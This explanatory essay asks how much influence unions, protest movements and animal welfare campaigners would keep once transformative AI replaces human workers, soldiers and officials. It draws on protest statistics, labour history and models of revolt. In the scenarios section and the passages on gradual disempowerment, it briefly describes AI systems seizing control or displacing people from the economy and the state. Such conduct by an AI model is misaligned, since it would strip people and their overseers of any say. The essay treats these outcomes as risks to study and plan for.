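# When organised groups can still shape outcomes after transformative AI

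## What do advocacy, power and transformative AI mean here?

Collective advocacy is organised effort by many people to change what governments, firms or other powerful actors do. The people who organise may want something for themselves, as a trade union does, or for others, as an animal welfare group does. Much of their influence today comes from the fact that powerful actors depend on them. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and shops need customers, so people can make a decision hard to sustain by acting together and refusing to work, pay taxes, enlist or buy. Artificial intelligence (AI) that could do most human work would reduce that dependence, and researchers and campaigners have begun to ask how much influence organised groups would then keep.

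Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. To illustrate the scale, *The Tsunami is Coming*, a long essay by an animal rights campaigner, notes that more than 80% of people made their living from farming when the industrial revolution began, compared with fewer than 3% in industrialised societies now. The definition depends on the size of the change rather than the kind of AI that causes it, so a brilliant system that hardly anyone used would not qualify. The transition is the period in which transformative AI arrives and reshapes the economy and the state. Two related terms describe AI's abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person.

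### A pledge about eggs

In 2016 the American fast-food chain Chick-fil-A said it would buy only cage-free eggs within a decade, something animal welfare groups had long pushed food companies to do. According to Fox News' *Fast-food chain Chick-fil-A retreats from decade-old egg pledge*, the company now calls that deadline uncertain, citing bird flu and industry conditions, while McDonald's and Starbucks have reportedly finished the same switch. Such pledges can slip even when AI is not involved. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from advocates, lists ten international companies that promised to use cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 and have not confirmed that they did so in Asia. One of them, Unilever, has said it will end its global commitment.

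Suppose a restaurant chain has kept its pledge for years when the transition comes. AI systems choose its suppliers, set its prices and run its kitchens. Most of its income comes from a government contract to feed people who no longer have jobs. The pledge is still on the company's website, but the shoppers and staff whose anger once deterred the chain from breaking it now matter little to the business. Campaigners who want to defend the pledge must first work out whom to approach. The chain's executives may still make the decision, or it may rest with the firm that supplies the purchasing system, the official who awards the contract, or an AI system that takes instructions from none of them.

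Some people think the example makes no sense. A post on an online forum, *the future will be weirder than that*, argues that only two futures are plausible: AI progress slows down, or superintelligence makes the world so strange that factory farming does not persist. A promise about cages would then be moot. The argument fits superintelligence better than it fits transformative AI in general. The industrial revolution upended work and government, and people went on eating eggs. Even if the post is right about farming, campaigners would presumably want other things from whoever was in charge, and they would still need some way of getting them. (Whether a pledge would last is a separate problem from whether anyone could win a new one.)

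### Leverage and persuasion

Campaigners have two broad ways to get what they want, leverage and persuasion. Leverage is the ability to make a decision-maker worse off by withholding something it needs or by disrupting its operations. Persuasion changes what a decision-maker wants or believes without making it worse off.

A little arithmetic shows how they differ. Say that campaigners ask a firm for a concession that would cost it C. If the firm refuses, they can inflict a loss of L, and the firm believes they will do so with probability p. Leaving everything else aside, the firm does better to give way when

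p × L > C

In an invented example, a strike would cost a firm 10 million, and the firm thinks there is an even chance that it will happen. The expected loss is 5 million, so the firm accepts a wage claim that costs 4 million. Then AI systems come on the market that could do the strikers' work for 3 million. The strike can now cost the firm at most 3 million, so the expected loss drops to 1.5 million and the firm turns down the same claim, even though the workers are as determined as before and the law is the same. Persuasion acts on the other side of the inequality, by lowering C. For example, an executive who comes to believe that caging hens is wrong counts the end of the cages partly as a benefit, which reduces C.

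*When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay on a personal website, mentions ordinary forms of leverage such as workers halting a factory, lorry drivers striking, police standing aside while a protest brings down a government, and soldiers mutinying. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on how AI shifts power among people, firms and states, lists forms of leverage against firms, including consumer choice, strikes, reputational pressure and litigation. It also lists ways to put pressure on the state, including voting, protest, civil disobedience, public opinion and jury nullification, in which jurors who reject a law acquit someone they believe broke it. Each of these works only if the target has a particular need or concern.

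| Lever | What people do | What the target must need or care about |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding work | Strike, work slowly, refuse certain tasks | Labour that it cannot replace quickly or cheaply |
| Withholding taxes | Refuse to pay | Revenue from those particular people |
| Withholding obedience | Ignore orders, mutiny, break a law openly | People who carry out its commands or comply with them |
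| Withholding purchases | Boycott a product or a company | Income from those customers |
| Withholding votes | Vote for an opponent | Winning elections in order to keep office |
| Disruption | Block a road, occupy a building, damage equipment | Something that must keep running and that protesters can reach |
| Going to court | Sue, or ask a judge to stop an action | Staying within the law, or avoiding those who enforce it |
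| Persuasion | Argue, show evidence, appeal to conscience | Truth, morality, reputation or its own interests, plus a willingness to listen |

People can still use disruption after jobs disappear, even though they no longer have labour to withhold. A striker takes away work she used to supply, but someone who has never supplied anything can block a gate, as long as guards or machines don't clear the road.

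Votes and court orders depend on people obeying or enforcing them. An election binds a president only if somebody will remove a president who loses and refuses to go. A judge commands no troops, and a judgment against a company depends on officials and banks to carry it out. Rapid change could also weaken votes and court orders. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by an organisation that gives careers advice, raises the possibility that elections continue but events move so fast between them that voters have little influence.

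Taxes connect a government's income to its people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, argues that a state which raised most of its money from AI capital would lose its incentive to attend to its citizens. It compares such a state to rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. The paper claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. A government can distribute oil money generously and still give its people very little say. Similarly, people whose government no longer depended on their taxes would lose their say, but they might still live comfortably.

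Reputational pressure can work through leverage or persuasion. A campaign that shames a company uses leverage if customers and staff leave, and persuasion if the chief executive hates to look cruel. In the egg case it could be either. Campaigners seldom need to know which while both are working, but they would need to know after the transition, because only the chief executive's dislike of looking cruel would still influence a company that no longer needed its customers.

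80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would lose their effectiveness if AI did all economic and military work. That condition is demanding, because a ruler who still needs a few thousand technicians gives those technicians leverage, though perhaps nobody else. Persuasion, like disruption, can work on a target that needs nothing from the people using it, and persuasion can work even if they can't harm the target. But it requires access, and the target can later change its mind without penalty.

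### Who holds power

How much groups can achieve with any lever depends on who makes the decisions. Power is distributed when many people or groups can each affect or block important decisions, and concentrated when a very small number of people make those decisions and no one else can block them. The world today is somewhere in between. According to 80,000 Hours, more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. It also says that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

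Four situations could follow the transition.

**In one scenario, many people hold power.** This could happen if capable AI ran cheaply on ordinary computers, or if laws spread its benefits and limited its owners' power. Voters, customers and courts would still have some influence, and a campaign would have many targets similar to today's.

**A few rivals hold power.** Several companies or governments have AI of similar strength, and each can block the others. Outsiders cannot block any of them directly, but they may still be useful to one rival against another if the rivals want supporters or legitimacy.

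**One small group holds power.** The group might be a ruling faction, a company's board or a single person. It might have gained that position through a power grab (seizing an institution in breach of its rules) or by outgrowing everyone else. A campaign can influence the group only through what the group still needs and what its members care about.

**AI systems hold power themselves.** They might seize control, or people might lose influence through gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Advocates would then have to appeal to the systems' goals or have shaped those goals earlier.

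Rivalry among AI systems would probably help people less than rivalry among human leaders does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that even a lasting balance between several competing AIs would be bad for human influence and for people's access to resources. It also argues that the balance would be unlikely to last, since a system with a small lead could widen it by using more computing power and improving itself. This second claim is a conjecture about how AI development would go, while the first assumes only that the competitors have no use for human allies.

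In 2025, animal advocates were already sorting futures by who would control AGI: a handful of companies and governments, who might be allies or competitors, large numbers of people, or AGI itself. They warned against waiting for AGI and lobbying afterwards, because by then its controllers may have closed themselves off from outsiders, or there may be too many of them for anyone to coordinate. The danger of too many controllers gets less attention than it should. A movement that once had to win over fifty food companies might face fifty million people with their own AI systems, yet campaigners tend to see widely spread power as good news. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly concludes that neither concentration nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can contest decisions and hold someone to account.

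*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could concentrate power both within countries and between them. Either can happen without the other. If one democracy had a commanding lead in AI and honest elections, its citizens would keep all the influence that comes with a vote, while people everywhere else would depend on its goodwill. If instead thirty countries of roughly equal strength were each ruled by a small clique with its own AI, no one would dominate the world, but hardly anyone could influence a government.

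Some writers doubt that the benign half of the first scenario could last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that a state that won a race to superintelligence could forcibly stop every other AI programme, and that any group controlling the system could also escape political checks at home. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise argues that liberal democracy would be unlikely to survive an American victory in such a race. Both papers assume that the people who run the system could use it against their own institutions. Whether they could depends a good deal on who else has access to it and how those institutions prepare.

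A mild version of the border problem already exists. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its hotels in the United States met its worldwide cage-free commitment in 2025, against 0% in Greater China, according to LiveNews.co.nz. Supply accounts for some of the gap, as the advocates concede. Law may also account for some of it, since at least nine American states require eggs sold there to come from cage-free hens, according to Fox News.

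### What can count as evidence

No one has observed a society after transformative AI, so every claim about advocacy in one is an inference. These inferences draw on several kinds of evidence, which have different weaknesses.

History shows which dependencies gave people influence and what happened when those dependencies weakened, but it has no example of a ruler who needed nobody. *The Tsunami is Coming* points out that even the harshest rulers so far have relied on the active support of a large part of the population. Rentier states are a partial comparison at best, because a government that can do without its people's taxes still needs human soldiers and officials.

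Political statistics compare many campaigns or countries, which reduces the risk of generalising from a few striking cases. But they describe a world in which human work matters, and their patterns may or may not continue when that changes. Suppose larger protests succeed more often than small ones. If this is because soldiers refuse to fire on their neighbours, an automated army would end the pattern, but the pattern might survive if large crowds succeed by changing leaders' minds. The correlation alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

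Formal models, such as the simple inequality above, show what follows from stated assumptions. They are good at exposing hidden premises, such as the assumption that a firm cannot replace its striking workers, but they cannot supply the numbers needed to apply them.

Researchers can directly measure which tasks present AI systems can do, how they respond to instructions, and whether employers use them in place of people. These measurements can show a dependence shrinking as it happens, but extending them into the future is harder. *The Tsunami is Coming* describes economists who expect AI to resemble earlier technologies, with new jobs replacing old ones, and AI researchers who expect steep trends in AI capabilities to break that pattern. Expert surveys do not settle the dispute. In a 2023 survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave answers 69 years apart to two nearly identical questions.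 They gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance that it would automate all human occupations by 2116.

Argued scenarios cover questions that can't be settled with data. 80,000 Hours tells an invented story in which a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, AI firms provide most American federal tax revenue by 2032, and by 2035 a few executives could take control openly but have no need to. A story like this shows how the steps could fit together and lets a critic pick out the weakest one, but it doesn't show how likely the outcome is. 80,000 Hours calls its economic routes to concentrated power quite speculative and lists several reasons why power might stay distributed. One is that AI research might not speed itself up enough to give any one developer a lasting lead.

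## What gives organised groups influence today?

*Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 paper by the political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth, contains the best-known statistics on protest. It compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. The nonviolent ones, which relied on methods such as strikes, boycotts and demonstrations, got what they wanted 53% of the time, against 26% for the violent ones. Nearly all the campaigns were trying to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or break away from a state, which are the hardest things to win from a ruler. The data leave out social and economic campaigns such as the American civil rights movement, so they are a poor guide to a dispute over wages or hen welfare.

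### Counting campaigns

Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. A campaign that won significant concessions, such as limited autonomy when it wanted independence, counted as a limited success. They counted every other campaign as a failure, including any still under way in 2006. Many movements use both peaceful and violent methods, but the researchers classified each campaign as either violent or nonviolent, calling it violent if it committed a significant amount of violence.

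Most of the violent campaigns came from a database of civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The researchers found the nonviolent ones by searching histories and reference works, then asking experts what they had missed. Historians seldom write about a protest movement that the police break up in its first week, so the nonviolent list probably leaves out many failures, which Stephan and Chenoweth call the study's major limitation. The civil war database has a similar gap, because a rebellion that the army crushes quickly never reaches 1,000 deaths, but nobody knows how far the two gaps cancel out.

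Other researchers dispute the comparison between nonviolent and violent campaigns. Alexei Anisin, whose criticisms appear in the encyclopedia entry *3.5% rule*, argues that the data omit failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions, and ignore the role of crowds that threw stones and burned cars. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, repeated and extended the analysis and found no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective. They add that their results are not evidence that nonviolence backfires.

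The claim that peaceful movements succeed twice as often as armed ones therefore looks doubtful. But unarmed people have brought down governments that wanted to stay in power. To judge whether they could still do so after the transition to transformative AI, we need to know how they did it.

### When soldiers stop obeying

When crowds defeat a government, it is usually because the people who carry out its orders stop doing so, and rarely because the crowds overpower it. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that violence against unarmed people tends to backfire on the regime, since soldiers and civil servants have less to fear from demonstrators than from rebels who might kill them. In Serbia in 2000, for example, security forces refused to shoot at protesters.

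The statistics partly support this account. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, those in which security forces stopped obeying the government on a large scale had more than four times the odds of success. (Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so success rates differed by a smaller factor.) Such defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. The researchers predicted that nonviolent methods would make defections more likely, but they found no significant effect after accounting for other factors. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a soldier who thinks the government is about to fall has a good reason to change sides.

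Almost half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without a breakdown in soldiers' loyalty. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that officials and other civilians sometimes abandon a regime when its soldiers do not, as happened in many of the European revolutions of 1989. Those regimes depended on clerks and party members as well as soldiers.

Chenoweth also proposed the "3.5% rule", the claim that no government has withstood a challenge from 3.5% of its population at a single peak event. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, estimates that this would be about 12 million people in the United States. According to the Harvard Kennedy School, Chenoweth's team estimates that 2 million to 4.8 million people joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump on 14 June 2025.

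The 3.5% rule has at least two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011–2014. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, a discussion paper first issued in 2020, Chenoweth calls it a tendency rather than a law. Most successful movements never reached 3.5% of the population, although the Harvard Kennedy School's profile of Chenoweth says the opposite. Large protests are associated with success, but people join more readily when the government already looks weak, so a crowd's size may partly reflect a victory that was coming anyway.

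Bahrain's 2011 protest movement failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most of the protesters were Shia Muslims. The Sunni monarchy had recruited its police and soldiers largely from other Sunnis, many of them foreigners, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to help in March 2011. Few of these forces had relatives among the protesters. The king depended less than most rulers do on the people who were protesting.

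### Why campaigns succeed less often now

By 2019 the list of campaigns had grown to 628. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, reports that the long-run averages had barely moved, at 51% for nonviolent campaigns and 26% for violent ones. But the success rate for nonviolent campaigns fell from 65% in the 1990s to less than 34% after 2010, and the rate for violent campaigns fell to 8%. The Nonviolent Action Lab, a research group at Harvard, reports that about 90% of movements specifically demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010.

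Chenoweth considers several explanations outside the movements: the surviving autocracies may be the toughest ones, governments may have learned to divide movements from within, or the United States may have stopped pressing its allies to respect human rights. Chenoweth gives more weight to changes in the movements themselves. The average campaign drew 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s and only 1.3% after 2010. Organisers came to rely on social media, which can draw a crowd quickly but doesn't build an organisation that can plan or negotiate. More than half of the nonviolent movements of the 2010s also had a violent fringe, up from about a third in earlier decades. In *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (2025), Chenoweth later put some of the blame on technology that favours autocrats.

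Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026), in *Only a Moment in Time?*, tested whether the decline was real and whether these explanations fit it. They used the pro-democracy campaigns from a different dataset, which covers campaigns with at least 1,000 participants. They estimated how much a campaign raised the chance that a dictatorship would become a democracy during the campaign or in the two years afterwards, and let that effect vary between 1900 and 2019. They detected no effect for most of the twentieth century. The effect became clearly positive in the early 1980s, peaked just before 2000 and disappeared by the mid-2010s.

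A handful of famous cases did not produce this pattern. The researchers had to reclassify more than 20 successes as failures before the peak flattened noticeably. The later decline was somewhat more fragile, and reclassifying about ten failures as successes substantially weakened it. On this evidence, the decades when protest looked so powerful were unusual.

Dahl and colleagues found that for most of the century, including the decades before the 1980s, mass campaigns made rulers more likely to lose office, even when democracy didn't follow. Protesters could force out a dictator, but the generals and party officials who remained decided what came next. After about 2010, the link between protest and rulers losing office disappeared too.

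Their data do not support Chenoweth's explanations. Campaigns shrank during the years when they worked best and grew again after 2010. Social diversity and coordinated leadership don't match the rise and fall in success either. Nor does measured repression, which was lower in the 2010s than in the 1980s. These measures are crude and could easily miss quieter methods of repression, such as surveillance or buying off potential defectors. Still, social media can't explain why protest so rarely led to democracy in 1960.

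Dahl and colleagues look instead to what elites stood to gain from reform. In the 1980s, American pressure on Ferdinand Marcos, the president of the Philippines, helped bring about early elections, and his supporters began to desert him. Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union weakened communist parties elsewhere. Later, autocrats could turn to China for money and diplomatic cover, and Western governments worried more about terrorism than about elections. The researchers regard these cases as suggestive and have not tested the explanation systematically. If the explanation is right, people power movements in the earlier period owed much of their success to the aims of a few powerful governments.

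The data end in 2019. IGCC's *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment* notes that youth-led protests have since toppled governments in Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Nepal and Madagascar. In Madagascar an army unit joined the protesters in October 2025, and its colonel became president. The protesters removed leaders, as crowds often did before 1980, but the future of several of these countries remains "up for grabs", according to Chenoweth and a colleague, Cebul, quoted by the Harvard Kennedy School.

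### What a strike withholds

Chenoweth also thinks that recent movements march too much and strike too little, because a general strike disrupts the economy and a march does not. In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise* (2000), the sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished two sources of workers' power. Structural power comes from a worker's place in the economy. Associational power comes from collective organisations such as unions, parties and works councils.

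Beverly Silver, in *Forces of Labor* (2003), used this distinction to study more than a century of labour unrest around the world, and divided structural power into two kinds. Workers have marketplace power when employers can't easily replace them, because skills are scarce or unemployment is low. They have workplace power when a stoppage at one point halts much more than their own work. A few hundred people who make a part that every car needs can shut down a whole car company, even if their skills are ordinary. Hospital workers in Hong Kong had workplace power when they went on strike in February 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, to demand that the government close the border with mainland China. Chenoweth reports that the government closed all but three crossings.

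Strikes at the Gdańsk shipyard in communist Poland show how organisation can add to workers' influence. In December 1970 the workers struck over food prices and marched into the city, where police and soldiers fired on them. Dozens of people died in Gdańsk and other ports. In August 1980 they struck again, but stayed inside the yard and formed a joint committee with hundreds of other workplaces. The government could no longer settle with one factory at a time, and within weeks it accepted their demand for independent unions. The shipbuilders' place in production had hardly changed since 1970, but they were far better organised, although the government was also deeper in debt and more anxious about the economy.

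The resulting union, Solidarity, grew to 10 million members within months, according to the Harvard Kennedy School. In December 1981 the government nonetheless declared martial law, arrested thousands of activists and later banned the union, and the army obeyed. Solidarity survived underground until talks in 1989 led to partly free elections, which it won. By then new strikes had hit the economy, and Moscow had made clear that it would not send troops. The workers had been able to do heavy damage to the economy all along, but for most of the 1980s the government was willing to accept it.

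Employers have often tried to escape strong unions by moving. Silver found that when car makers shifted production to countries such as Brazil, South Africa and South Korea, militant unions appeared there within a few decades. A firm that moves its factory still needs workers, and the new workers eventually discover that they have structural power too. Relocation is therefore a poor comparison for automation that removes the need for workers altogether.

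### Taxes, armies and the vote

States have needed people for even longer than factories have. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers granted many rights while trying to pay for wars. A king who wanted more money or men had to get them from subjects who could hide their grain, evade recruiters or revolt. Force was expensive and often failed, so rulers accepted parliaments, heard petitions and confirmed legal rights in return for cooperation. Few of them meant to give ordinary people a say in government, but each deal left an institution that people could use in later bargaining.

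Tilly's theory also predicts what happens when rulers can get their resources elsewhere. After 1945 many new states received weapons and money from foreign powers, and he thought this helped their armies to grow strong without much bargaining with civilians. (Rentier states raise a similar problem.)

In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi explained why even a strong government prefers willing taxpayers. She described "quasi-voluntary compliance", in which people pay because they think the government will keep its promises and that others are paying too, while knowing that it may punish them if they don't. If one taxpayer in twenty cheats, inspectors can probably chase most of the cheats, but if half do, there aren't enough inspectors and honest people begin to feel like fools. A government that loses the public's trust may therefore lose far more revenue than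 a few protesters could withhold.

Levi applied similar reasoning to military service in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997). One of her cases was Australia, where the government asked voters to approve conscription for overseas service in 1916 and again in 1917. Voters refused both times, and Australia kept fighting with volunteers.

Some laws tied the vote to military service. Before the First World War, roughly two in five British men could not vote. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men aged 19 or over who had served in the war. It also disqualified many conscientious objectors for five years. Swedish campaigners had earlier demanded "one man, one gun, one vote". In the United States, the argument that anyone old enough to be drafted was old enough to vote helped lower the voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War.

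It is harder to show that mass armies generally caused the vote to spread. Russia introduced near-universal military service for men in 1874 but had no elected national parliament until 1906. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a war or any plan to draft them. Many countries widened the franchise around 1918, but rulers then both needed soldiers and feared revolution, and the effects of the two are difficult to separate. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), Adam Przeworski studied extensions of the vote around the world and concluded that poorer men mostly won it through the threat of unrest, while women more often gained it because parties hoped to win their support.

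There is better evidence that mass war changed what governments did for the people who fought. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compares inheritance taxes across two centuries and finds that governments taxed rich estates much more heavily after mobilising for mass war, while a wider franchise had little effect. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) attributes the rise of mass armies to railways, which could move and feed millions of men, and their decline to weapons that strike accurately from far away. If this account is right, technology has already made governments less dependent on soldiers once.

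### Everyday policy in a democracy

Most advocacy seeks less than a revolution, and in rich countries most of it takes place under elected governments. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the most cited attempt to measure who influences such a government. They collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether Americans favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, and counted how many of 43 powerful interest groups were on each side. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

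Gilens and Page found that the views of average citizens, taken alone, predicted policy fairly well. When they added the affluent and interest groups to the same model, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. A coefficient of zero would mean that if two proposals were equally popular with the affluent and with interest groups, the one average citizens preferred would be no more likely to become policy.

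Critics replied that average and affluent Americans usually want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) argued that the method could badly underestimate the influence of average citizens because their views correlate so closely with those of the affluent. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Enns, 2015) pointed out that ordinary people would get most of what they wanted even if politicians listened only to the rich.

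Gilens and Page answered that getting your way because richer people agree with you is not the same as having influence. They are right about what influence means, but their data cannot show that average citizens have almost none. The two groups agree nine times out of ten, so only the few disagreements can show whose views matter, and in those the two groups got their way almost equally often.

The finding on interest groups is less disputed and matters more for advocacy. Groups with mass memberships, such as trade unions and the pensioners' organisation AARP, had a measurable influence on policy, with a coefficient of 0.24 against 0.43 for business groups. So organising appears to give people influence that unorganised public opinion may not have. However, the study included only groups that were already powerful, and doesn't show whether politicians responded to their votes, their money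 or their arguments.

### Which kinds of influence depend on need?

Strikes, mutinies and the bargains that Tilly and Levi describe all work only if the target needs people. They account for most cases in which ordinary people forced an unwilling ruler to give way.

Elections and interest groups depend more on institutions. An American senator listens to AARP because its members vote, whether or not anyone needs their labour. Public opinion works mainly through the same institutions, though it can also make officials uneasy about carrying out an order. Protests that succeeded between the 1980s and the 2010s seem to have relied heavily on elites and foreign governments that preferred reform to repression, and that preference has apparently changed since.

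Some cases fit more than one category. Chenoweth describes how white business owners in South Africa began to support the movement against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. Some may have come to believe apartheid was wrong, and others may have wanted their factories to run again.

An institution can also outlive the need that helped create it. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither country took the vote away from those who would once have been drafted. But both governments still needed their citizens to work and pay taxes, so neither case shows what would happen if all of those needs disappeared at once.

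## What influence remains when AI can replace workers, soldiers and officials?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people reasonably well because they need people to run them. They think that if AI took over the work, elections and shops could carry on as before while people lost influence over both. This could happen without anyone seizing power, simply because firms and governments kept choosing whatever was cheaper or worked better.

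### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two kinds of control that people have over institutions. Explicit control consists of deliberate acts, such as voting, boycotting a company or going on strike. Implicit control comes from an institution's need for human work and thought, and it operates even when nobody is trying to influence anything. A government that wants a productive workforce has a reason to pay for schools whether or not parents campaign for them. The researchers suspect that implicit control matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

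People's economic power as workers is closely connected to their power as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Most of what the economy produces is therefore for people who earned their money by helping to produce something else. If wages disappeared, people would lose their power as workers. Unless they received money some other way, they would also lose much of their power as customers, because a boycott by people with nothing to spend does not reduce a shop's sales.

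Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to do the arithmetic and also know which sum to do. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, similarly notes that when machines replaced heavy manual work in the industrial revolution, people moved into jobs that required more thought. If AI can do the thinking as well, people may have no better jobs to move into.

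The rest of the argument depends on competition. A company that insists on human managers loses business to rivals that use AI, and a country that insists on human soldiers and regulators falls behind other countries. Companies that profit from AI can then spend some of that money lobbying for laws that help them replace more people.

Competition does not always prevent countries from protecting workers. Rich countries ban child labour and limit working hours, although some of their competitors do neither. The researchers accept that governments could require human oversight or restrict what AI may own, but they expect such rules to be mainly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that gave up the benefits of AI might become too weak to have much influence.

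### Taxes, soldiers and judges

A government that relied on taxes from AI companies, instead of taxes on people's wages and spending, would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated and more reason to look after the companies. Carvalho thinks that early in this change, income tax receipts would fall sharply just as unemployed people needed more help. The government would therefore have to negotiate new taxes with the AI industry, which would gain a say in how the money was spent.

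Carvalho also describes a future with much less to tax. Today, a wealthy family that owns a car factory sells the cars, pays its workers and spends the profits on food, cooks and gardeners, and the state taxes nearly every step. With good enough robots, the family could convert the factory to make more robots, use them to farm its land and run its house, and hardly buy or sell anything. The state could still tax the land or the robots themselves, but it would need some way to make the family pay.

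Soldiers and police can refuse an order, as Serbian forces did in 2000, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Automated forces that worked as intended would do neither. AI surveillance might also let a government break up a protest movement before it gathered a large crowd.

Surveillance is the one part of this with some evidence so far. According to Carvalho, research by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial recognition technology, and that the purchases reduce unrest. But those governments still rely on human police to make arrests, so the research doesn't show what would happen if the police were machines.

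Officials and judges have discretion too. A clerk can overlook a missed deadline, and a judge can interpret a harsh law narrowly. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help draft laws and perhaps to decide cases, which could reduce corruption and speed up decisions. AI could also make the law so complicated that people couldn't use it against the state without a machine to explain it.

Carvalho points out that even a feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk, a blacksmith and peasants to grow his food, and couldn't replace them however brutally he treated them. Carvalho thinks AI would end this dependence whether a few companies controlled the technology or anybody could run it cheaply. In the second case, the winners would be people who already had money and connections and could now use machines instead of hiring workers. He calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but bad enough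 to plan for.

### Losing influence without becoming poor

People could lose most of their influence and still live well. Kulveit and his co-authors call this relative disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and ordinary people receive 60 of them, mostly as wages. Decades later it produces 2,000 units, and the same number of people receive 120 as benefits or dividends. Their average income has doubled, but their share has dropped from 60% to 6%. Most businesses now produce for somebody else, perhaps for AI companies that want more data centres. People still vote, but the politicians they elect rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

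In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich. AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy, making food and housing unaffordable while entertainment costs almost nothing. The researchers think this could end in human extinction.

The first outcome need not lead to the second. People with 6% of an enormous economy could easily afford to eat, unless the prices of scarce things rose faster than their incomes or whoever was paying them stopped. Much depends on what would happen if the payments stopped, and on whether the people who controlled the money would have anything to fear.

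### What a threat of revolt is worth

People who can't usefully strike might still revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson (1999), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, developed an influential model of what people can gain by threatening revolt. In the model, a rich elite rules a poor majority who can't vote but can threaten unrest or revolution. The elite may share some of its income, or even grant the vote, if it would lose less that way than in a revolution.

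Acemoglu (2019), in *Political Economy Lecture 8*, sets out a simple version in which θ is the share of all income that goes to the rich. The poor therefore have 1 − θ. Suppose that a revolt takes everything from the rich but destroys a share μ of the economy in the process. The poor end up with 1 − μ, so they gain by revolting when 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, or more simply when

θ > μ

The size of the two classes doesn't affect whether the poor would gain from a revolt, because the same number of poor people divide the income before and after it. If the rich take half of all income and a revolt would destroy 30% of it, the poor would go from 50% of the original total to 70%. To remove the incentive to revolt, the rich would have to cut their share to 30%.

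This condition treats every revolt as a success. Adding a chance of success, p, helps to show what AI might change. (The addition and the numbers that follow are illustrations and do not come from Acemoglu and Robinson.) Assume also that people whose revolt fails end up with nothing. A revolt is then worth p(1 − μ) on average, and the rich can avoid one by leaving the poor at least that much:

1 − θ ≥ p(1 − μ)

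The table keeps μ at 0.3 and changes only the chance of success.

| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Smallest share the rich must leave the poor | Largest share the rich can keep |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 30% |
| 80% | 56% | 44% |
| 50% | 35% | 65% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 96.5% |

An automated army and good surveillance could move a country from the top of this table to the bottom even if its laws didn't change.

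AI would probably affect the other quantities as well. As wages disappeared, the rich would receive a larger share of income, and everybody else would have more to gain from a revolt. A revolt could do less damage if robots kept the factories running, or more if the owners disabled them before fleeing. But the poor can never force the rich to leave them a larger share than p, so when p is very small, these changes don't help them much.

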